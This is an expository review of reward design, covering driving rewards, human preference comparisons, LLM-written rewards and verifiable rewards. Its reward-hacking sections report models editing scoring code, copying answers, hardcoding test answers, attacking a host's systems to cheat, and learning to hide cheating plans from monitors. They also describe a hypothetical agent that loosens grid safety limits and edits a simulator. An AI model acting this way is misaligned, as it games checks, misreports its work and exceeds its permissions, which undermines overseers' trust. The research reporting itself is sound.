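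The 13 papers reward or penalize behavior such as overtaking, changing lanes or leaving the center of the lane. These rewards and penalties often encourage good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Eight of the 13 are among the ten papers studied in detail, and none of the eight separated these rewards and penalties from the task itself or discussed a safe form of them, such as potential-based shaping. The mild loophole has the same cause. In a racing game, the car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line, because it was rewarded for being there.

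For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. One of the reward functions, from the paper that introduced the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point for each meter of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage, as much as the car earns by moving 0.02 millimeters. On a one-kilometer trip, the car that crashes halfway scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. These figures rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but the ranking hardly depends on them. In all seven reward functions that failed the check, the crashing car scored at least 500 points more than the parked car, and none subtracted more than 100 for the collision.

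### The crash risk at which a car would still set out

A reward can put a crash, a parked car and a finished trip in the right order and still make the car reckless. Let C, P and S be the returns from these three outcomes. If the car crashes with probability q, setting out has an expected return of qC + (1 − q)S. This equals the return from staying parked when

q = (S − P)/(S − C).

This crash probability is called the indifference point. The car does better to set out if its probability of crashing is lower, and to stay where it is if the probability is higher.

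One of the two rewards that passed the second check comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 for each 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, and the 2018 paper sets a time limit of 20 seconds.

| Outcome | Steps | Step penalties | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
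| Crosses safely | 20 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

So q = 1.8/10.9, or about 0.165. The car would set out even if the chance of a crash were nearly one in six per crossing. A crossing is about 20 meters long, so that rate means a collision every 110 meters. This calculation leaves out discounting, but with the paper's training γ of 0.99, q is still about 0.13.

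The time limit also affects the answer. When something blocks the car's view, the paper allows 60 seconds instead of 20, so a parked car loses 3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, q rises to 0.35. The car would then accept twice the risk when it can see less.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a collision about once per kilometer would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that even a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often. Matching this driver would mean at most one crash in about 100,000 crossings, which would require a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. The comparison is rough, because intersections are more dangerous than most stretches of road, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. But no reasonable correction would make a penalty of 10 large enough.

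Designers may choose a small crash penalty because a large one could keep an untrained agent from ever learning to drive. An agent that crashes on one crossing in ten would lose an average of 18,000 per attempt under the larger penalty, so it would quickly learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value. They also object that how small the penalty has to be depends on how well the agent currently drives, which has nothing to do with the task. Their argument is sound, although they didn't train an agent to show that either method works.

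### Terms that are hard to write

Finding these faults is much easier than writing a good reward. Suppose the designer rewards progress, measured as the share of the route the car has covered. A taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway then gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes, and most passengers probably would too.

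The terms also have different units, such as minutes, liters of fuel and injuries. One suggestion is to convert them all into money. Public agencies already do this, even for loss of life. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. The right terms may also change with the region, the weather and the type of road, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

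Testing a reward in a few difficult scenes can miss its flaws. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a kind of scene that simple ratings of difficulty had classed as easy.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

In trial-and-error design, the designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and adjusts the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The designer may end up with a reward that works well with one learning algorithm but badly with others.

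The test used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number, removed the obviously wrong combinations, and trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196 rewards. They ranked the rewards by the task metric, changed one setting and ranked them again. To compare algorithms, which took longer to train, they used 107 rewards that people had written. The correlation in the table is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

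| What changed | Rewards | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| One of four algorithms for another | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

How well a reward did in one setting therefore barely predicted how well it would do in another. This is least surprising for γ, which is part of the task. But the correlation was just as low across learning rates, and the learning rate (how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates) has no effect on which policy is best. All 107 rewards made the right policy optimal in at least the easier layouts of the grid, but they differed in how well each algorithm learned from them. The metric was added up over all of training, so a reward ranked low if the agent learned slowly from it, even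 if the agent did well in the end.

### How practitioners choose their numbers

In the same paper's study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. On average they tried about four rewards. Of the rewards they submitted, 25 made the right policy optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 still did when they were in opposite corners.

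The usual mistake was to rate each situation on its own. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, reasoning that this was best, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, though each number looks sensible. When the food is nine steps away, visiting it gains about 7, because the agent earns 0.7 more per step than it would at the water for about ten steps before thirst returns. It then loses about 12 on the nine steps back, when it is hungry and thirsty and earns 1.3 less per step than it would have by staying. According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants rated situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

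All but one of the participants added guidance to the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the task metric alone. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but it is weaker evidence than the computer experiments, because participants could win a bonus for how well their reward worked with the algorithm they had chosen and had no reason to care about the others.

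The paper recommends defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. This distinction is an old one, and applying it would have exposed most of the unsafe shaping in the driving papers.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

People who misjudge single numbers may still be good at comparing whole trips. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far a reward agrees with such comparisons. A person looks at pairs of trajectories (records of what the agent did from start to finish) and says which of each pair is better. The designer then calculates both returns. If P is the number of pairs on which the reward agrees with the person and Q the number on which it disagrees, the coefficient is

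(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward and Y those that tie only for the person. With no ties, agreeing on 12 pairs out of 15 gives 9/15 = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1, and complete disagreement gives −1.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps designers. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's choice for each pair, and the returns that their current weights gave. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042).

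With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it is interesting that it appeared at all, because the control group had the returns and could have counted the agreements themselves. The work was still slow for participants who saw the coefficient. They adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

A reward function can have a high coefficient and still have the fault that the indifference point reveals. The reward for crossing intersections ranks a safe crossing above staying parked and staying parked above a crash, so it scores a perfect 1 on those three pairs, yet an agent maximizing it would accept a crash on one crossing in six. Comparing single trajectories can't detect this fault because it concerns probabilities. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the coefficient, defines it for distributions of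 trajectories, so a person could also compare staying parked with a trip that has a 1% chance of a crash. The paper warns that the score misleads if the stated preferences aren't the person's real ones, and people may well be bad at judging small probabilities.

Muslimani and colleagues also let a program choose weights to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient, and tested this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Given 118 comparisons that favored aggressive driving, the program learned a large reward for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. Given comparisons that favored timid driving, it learned a large collision penalty and no reward for overtaking. The cars trained on these rewards drove accordingly. The aggressive ones hit other cars more often than cars trained on the game's default reward, but they didn't finish in significantly better positions.

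### Starting from outcomes

A comparison can show that a reward is wrong without showing which term is missing. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have the designer start by listing the aims of the task and repeatedly asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" becomes saving time, which the car can measure in seconds, and "avoid tolls" becomes saving money. The designer then draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that covers them all.

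The weights come from questions about made-up trips, each chosen to cut the range of possible answers roughly in half. Suppose a minute is worth somewhere between $0 and $2 to a passenger. If the passenger would pay $10 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least $1, and the next question can be about paying $15. Seven questions narrow the value to within two cents. Each question concerns something the earlier answers left open, so no two answers can contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means a careless answer goes unnoticed and permanently rules out the true weights.

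They prove their results about the algorithms but report no experiments. The first step also still depends on judgment. Their example uses peak acceleration as a proxy for collisions, but hitting a pedestrian may jolt a heavy car no more than braking hard to avoid one, so a penalty on peak acceleration could discourage the emergency stop.

### Without running the environment

The checks on crashes and parked cars needed only arithmetic, which helps when running a car or a large simulation is slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method, EARS, that learns a whole reward function without running the environment. Two language models discuss the task and write a few measurable features, with a guess at the range of each. A program then makes up trajectories by picking a total for each feature,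 collects preferences between pairs of them, and fits the feature weights to those preferences.

One test was insulin dosing for diabetes, with a known reward that put health risks first. A language model answered the questions based on a realistic description of the aims, and the resulting reward had a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.85 with the known one. When a model wrote the reward directly from the same description, the coefficient was 0.27. More detailed instructions did not help the direct method in this test. Its coefficient was at most 0.21 even when the description came from a model that had seen the known reward's code.

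In a highway task that required balancing speed against safe distances, however, EARS did worse than writing the reward function directly when both methods used the realistic description. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't use answers from people. Some of the imagined trajectories are physically impossible, and it isn't known whether people could compare them sensibly.

### Language models that rewrite the reward

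Eureka, a system introduced in 2023, uses a language model to design rewards by trial and error. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent does best on the task metric, and shows the model how each term in that reward changed during training. The model then revises that reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which Eureka's model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The trained agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

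Many variants followed. The same paper compared six systems under equal conditions and found most of them surprisingly similar. Of 30 design choices it tested separately, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarizing the feedback. Further rounds brought steadily smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted weights and rarely changed a reward's structure.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, blame fixed rules that decide which past attempts the model sees. In their runs of a system with such rules, 77% of 684 rewards failed to beat the best so far and never appeared in a later prompt, so the model couldn't learn from them. Their own system, ARBO, uses an agent that can search every earlier reward, score, training curve and error message, and keeps notes on what to try next.

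On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, ARBO's best rewards led to an average success rate of 92%, compared with 71% for five earlier systems that used the same model and the same number of attempts. The task metric defined the task correctly but gave agents little guidance for learning it. Agents trained directly on that metric, with a reward only for success, had a success rate of 1.4%.

ARBO's largest advantage came on the 14-substation power grid, where it scored 192.8% above the average of the other systems, most of which completed none of the 16 test scenarios. That percentage depends on where the competition's organizers set zero, which they chose to be the score of an agent that does nothing. If the scores were 10 and 29.3, for example, adding 100 to both would shrink the gain from 193% to under 18%. The number of completed scenarios is easier to interpret. On traffic signals, where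 the agent gets feedback at every step, ARBO finished slightly behind the average of the others, and with a weak language model it hardly improved on anything.

### A metric fixed in advance

These systems look for the reward R that maximizes

F(policy trained on R)

where F is the task metric. Somebody has to fix F before the search begins. Li and colleagues keep the program that calculates it out of the agent's reach, which stops the agent from tampering with the score but can't make the score a good one. The search finds a reward that guides learning toward F. Deciding what F should be is the original problem of specification, in a new place.

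*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a case where F was poor. For its humanoid robots, F was the reward supplied with the simulator. Nine of the 67 trained policies scored above 75% of the maximum, and the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To check whether the search was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backward and one that rocked in place. These scored about as well, so the problem was the metric. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, both of whom also wrote the paper, but a large panel isn't needed to confirm these failures.

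Some systems use no metric and instead have a model judge images of what the agent did. The model can't judge what the images don't show, such as contact force. Even people's ratings of whether a task was complete correlated only weakly with the scores on the care tasks (0.36), compared with 0.78 on simpler robot-arm tasks.

Moving the problem to the metric has advantages, because a metric doesn't have to guide learning and can score a policy over thousands of trips at once. It can therefore express aims that no Markov reward can, such as the grid operator's 99% reliability threshold, and the search only has to find a reward whose trained policy scores well on the metric. But measuring rare failures takes many trials. To be 95% sure that a car crashes on fewer than one crossing in 100,000, a tester has to see about 300,000 crossings without a crash. Doing this for each of the 128 rewards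 in one of ARBO's searches would take about 38 million crossings.

Driving does have some official metrics. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automatic system switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver makes this figure worse but improves the distance per collision, and that neither figure accounts for how difficult the driving was. A car driven only on an empty ring road would therefore do well on both.

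## Software and proofs graded by a checker

A computer can test a short program in seconds and check a mathematical proof line by line, whereas showing that a car is safe can take hundreds of thousands of trips. Developers use these checks to train language models. The model writes code or a proof, a second program checks it, and the result is the reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

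The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes only at the end, and is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25. The program then adjusts the model to make the passing answers, which scored above the average, more likely and the failing ones, which scored below it, less likely.

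A checker can grade a program or proof without anyone knowing a correct answer in advance, which a reward for copying a desired policy would require. But the reward is sparse. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the other groups.

### Proofs

Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step. If the training program also rejects proofs that leave gaps or add their own axioms, a reward of 1 means that the statement follows from the accepted axioms. The designer doesn't have to anticipate how a model might prove it, because any valid proof will do.

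The designer has to state the theorem correctly. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Without the word "positive" it is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no model could earn the reward for proving it. It is harder to notice when the assumptions in a statement contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a model can earn the reward with a short proof unrelated to the intended theorem.

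Lean can also check the steps of an unfinished proof, which makes the reward less sparse. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to verify the steps as well as the finished proof. However, a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion, and a model could collect rewards for such steps much as the bicycle agent did for riding in circles.

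*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification on every input. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The designer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of conditions for a website that customers should find pleasant to use.

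### Tests

Most training on code uses tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a test suite might cover 100 of them. A program can therefore pass every test and still be wrong, for example by storing only the 100 expected answers.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, describes how it turns real software projects into training tasks. The team takes a change that programmers made to fix a problem, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the old code. The tests must fail on the old code and pass with the fix in place. The model reads a description of the problem and earns the reward if its own fix passes the tests.

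This procedure shows that the tests distinguish the old code from the repaired code, but they may still not match the description. Some tests required the exact spelling mistakes in the original fix, and others checked features missing from the description. A model that followed the description would have received no reward. The Qwen Team used another language model to find and remove such tasks. Tasks that its models never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks they usually solved, so repeated failure doesn't always mean a task is hard.

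### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. The circling boat is an early example, but that agent had no way of knowing what its designers wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes models that can explain the intention and still act against it. METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a range of programming and research tasks. In some attempts, o3 changed the scoring code or copied the answer its work would be compared with. After one such attempt, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

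METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's attempts on a broad set of software tasks called HCAST. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it happened in every attempt. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function there. The true rates on both sets may be higher than reported, since METR's two ways of finding suspicious attempts each missed cases the other found. The models earn no reward during these evaluations, so METR takes the behavior as evidence of what they learned in training.

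A clever solution can be hard to distinguish from a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a prime-number detector to reject 7. They told models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any pass counted as cheating. When the researchers changed one expected value, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, but on only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming puzzles. When they added contradictory tests to the software repairs, it cheated on 54%.

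How often GPT-5 cheated on the puzzles depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With contradictory tests, it cheated on 92% of the puzzles under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model to pass all the tests, but that instruction doesn't account for most of the cheating, since the rate stayed above 85% under a prompt without it. On the software repairs, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, while letting the model stop and ask for human help reduced it to 9%.

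METR had less success with prompts. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts under the original prompt, and in 70% to 95% when METR asked it not to cheat or asked it to use only intended methods. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating. The strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench also worked less well on o3 than on GPT-5, and o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles.

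### Newer evidence

These rates come from impossible tasks, so they don't show how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Across seven leading agents, judges classified 57.1% of attempts as reward hacking, and prompts about valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted solutions they had recognized as invalid. The paper calls its rate a lower bound, but that seems doubtful for real work, where shortcuts may be rarer or harder to find.

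*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping the results. Hidden tests combined the same features. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of attempts, the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply stored the answers to the visible tests.

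Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. But an honest programmer whose two features don't work together would also have a gap, so the measure includes ordinary mistakes. This may explain why they found larger gaps in weaker models, whereas Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating in stronger ones. Weaker models make more mistakes, while passing an impossible test takes some ingenuity. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes the evidence on capability as mixed. Newer Claude models, for instance, cheated less than an older one on the impossible tasks.

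Rogero also reports a June 2026 audit by the software company Cursor. A model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at another set of software repairs and judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

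### Penalizing the shortcuts

The Qwen Team tried to stop this behavior during training. It had already removed later changes from the projects' records and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Models still found the original solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team therefore added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt against a list of known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. Another model regularly reviewed new attempts for shortcuts to add to the list. The table gives the averages on three sets of software repairs.

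| Result of the attempt | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would choose the model trained without the monitor, although it passed far fewer tasks honestly. But the 0.6% is probably too low, because the same monitor penalized shortcuts and measured how often they occurred. A model that learned to hide its shortcuts would look the same as one that had stopped taking them. Rogero reports evidence of this from a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which models wrote out plans to cheat during training and could learn to conceal those plans when the reward penalized them.

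METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring code, instead of penalizing the model. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but those tests required wrong answers that a model could hardly have guessed without seeing them. Hiding the tests also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored their performance, though they could still write code that recognized the tests.

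### What else cheating teaches

A model may learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins, when developers often train it to imitate another model's answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles, where an answer's mathematical correctness could be checked separately from whether it passed the tests. Models learned to cheat even when only 1% of the answers they imitated were cheats. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

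According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned reward hacking also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Anthropic also reported that training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that exploiting them doesn't teach it to disobey instructions. Rogero calls this more successful than the alternatives but adds that it has gaps and that researchers don't fully understand why it works. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) sought the same protection by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. When the model then learned to cheat on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, the documents did not prevent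 wider misbehavior.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

For much of what people want, such as a clear explanation or an attractive web page, nobody can write a test. The designer can instead show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a neural network to predict their choices. If this network, called a reward model, gives answers A and B the scores R_A and R_B, it usually predicts that people will prefer A with probability

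1/(1 + e^(R_B − R_A)).

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the higher-scored option is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices, and the scores then serve as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and game-playing agents from choices between short video clips.

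The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment, and people can judge only what they see. In an early failure that Rogero recounts, a simulated claw fooled its human judge by hovering in front of a ball instead of grasping it. A reward model can also reward things nobody intended it to. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. It had trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "nerdy" personality, and that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on some of those answers, which strengthened the tendency.

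*The Verification Horizon* uses people's reactions during ordinary work instead of a reward model. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each reply as positive, negative or neutral. Only 3.5% of the reactions were positive and 20% were negative, since people rarely praise work that is merely correct. Training on these labels improved the assistant by up to 13.3 percentage points on the team's own benchmarks. The method still relies on a model to interpret what people meant, and senior engineers are probably better than most users at noticing faulty code.

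### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgment into smaller questions, such as whether a menu opens or whether the text fits on the page. A language model answers them, and the answers add up to a reward. The Qwen Team tested rubrics with an average of about 26 questions on 671 web-design tasks. The resulting ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 with the ranking by human judges, depending on which model applied the rubrics.

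However, the rubric scores agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two web pages. This figure may count ties as a separate outcome, which would lower agreement. Random errors largely cancel out in a ranking over hundreds of tasks, and partly in training, but models can learn to exploit errors that are consistently in the same direction. When the judge saw only the code and pictures of the page, models learned to write increasingly long code because it raised their scores.

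To fix this, the Qwen Team had a program click buttons, fill in forms and scroll through the page in a browser, then showed the judge what happened. Models trained on the judge's scores did better on new tasks, and their code stayed about the same length. Using the judge to select training examples also raised a model's score from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation. However, a page that works can still be unpleasant to use, and the rubric covers only what its writer thought to include.

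### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can be sure that increasing a proxy reward will never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. It is unhackable if no such pair exists, though it may still score two policies equally when one has a higher true reward.

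Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. The proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because skipping the kitchen can never lose more true value than cleaning another room adds. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

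Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A robot that cleans the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores only 0.9 on the proxy, but its true value is 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are possible, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes Markov rewards and finitely many states and actions.

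Suppose an agent can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow, and that the proxy and the true reward agree about which policies are best and worst. Suppose also that a third policy is 60% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but only 40% of the way on the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies is 50% of the way on both. It therefore ranks below the third policy on the proxy and above it on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy avoids this only if every policy is equally far along on both, which means that the two rankings are identical.

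Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't rule out hacking. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, unless the policies don't really differ. A correct formal statement of the theorem also prevents hacking when the designer wants only a valid proof, because the reward then ranks policies exactly as the designer does.

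The definition is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though no dishwashing robot would ever find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and say a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their advice not to optimize learned rewards as if they were safe is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show how likely or how severe the harm would be.

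*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than an ordinary starting policy. By this standard, a coding model that cheats on some tasks isn't reward hacking overall if training has also made it more useful.

### Objectives over outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* asks when it would be disastrous to optimize a proxy reward that depends only on the outcome. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator to keep the tests passing. The designer could forbid both actions once they were known, but the paper argues that there are too many other possibilities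 to list.

The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than the value of leaving an untrained agent in charge, which is useless but mostly harmless. Its main theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then maximizes it perfectly.
- Which results the agent can achieve is unrelated to which outcomes are good.
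- Knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

Under these assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires a proxy that contains at least

D/p

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary reward, and it grows as that result gets closer to zero.

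Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary reward is 0.01, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Developers already train models on far more data than that. The paper suggests that the requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. But picking out a safe outcome takes far less information unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

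The assumption that outcomes have unrelated values is also hard to accept, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. The paper relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have equal values, while the values of different groups are unrelated. The paper argues that the requirement would still be enormous, but this argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally achievable. A broad group such as "no blackouts this year" could be achievable in most environments even if no exact course of events in it is.

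A more encouraging theorem in the paper shows that, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy lets the agent do better than an untrained one, provided a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its starting behavior. This requires that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the right penalty. The paper's results also don't cover cases where a designer keeps correcting the reward during training, as the Qwen Team did when it added new shortcuts to its monitor's list.

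## The claim that any goal can be encoded

The reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. The grid operator's reliability threshold and tasks about what a robot could still undo both count against it. But such cases can't settle the question, because a defender can always reply that the goal was unreasonable or that the state left something out. Settling it requires a general account of which goals a reward can express. Researchers have tried to develop one by starting either from the policies a designer would accept or from the outcomes a designer would prefer.

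### Two stations and two flags

A robot rides a shuttle that goes back and forth between stations A and B, whatever the robot does. At each stop it raises a red flag or a blue one. Its owner wants a different color at each station but doesn't mind which station gets which. If the state is just the current station, the robot has four deterministic policies. The owner would accept two of them, red at A and blue at B or the reverse.

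The flags don't affect the shuttle, so every policy visits each station equally often. Starting from A, the discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ²) to A and γ/(1 − γ²) to B. A policy's return is the first number times the reward for its flag at A, plus the second times the reward for its flag at B. Let V(red, blue) be the return from red at A and blue at B. Then

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

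because both sides contain the same four terms. If the two acceptable policies are both optimal, the left side is twice the best possible return. Neither policy on the right can exceed the best return, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal. The looser standard, on which the acceptable policies only have to be near-optimal and better than the rest, fails too, because two larger numbers can't have the same sum as two smaller ones.

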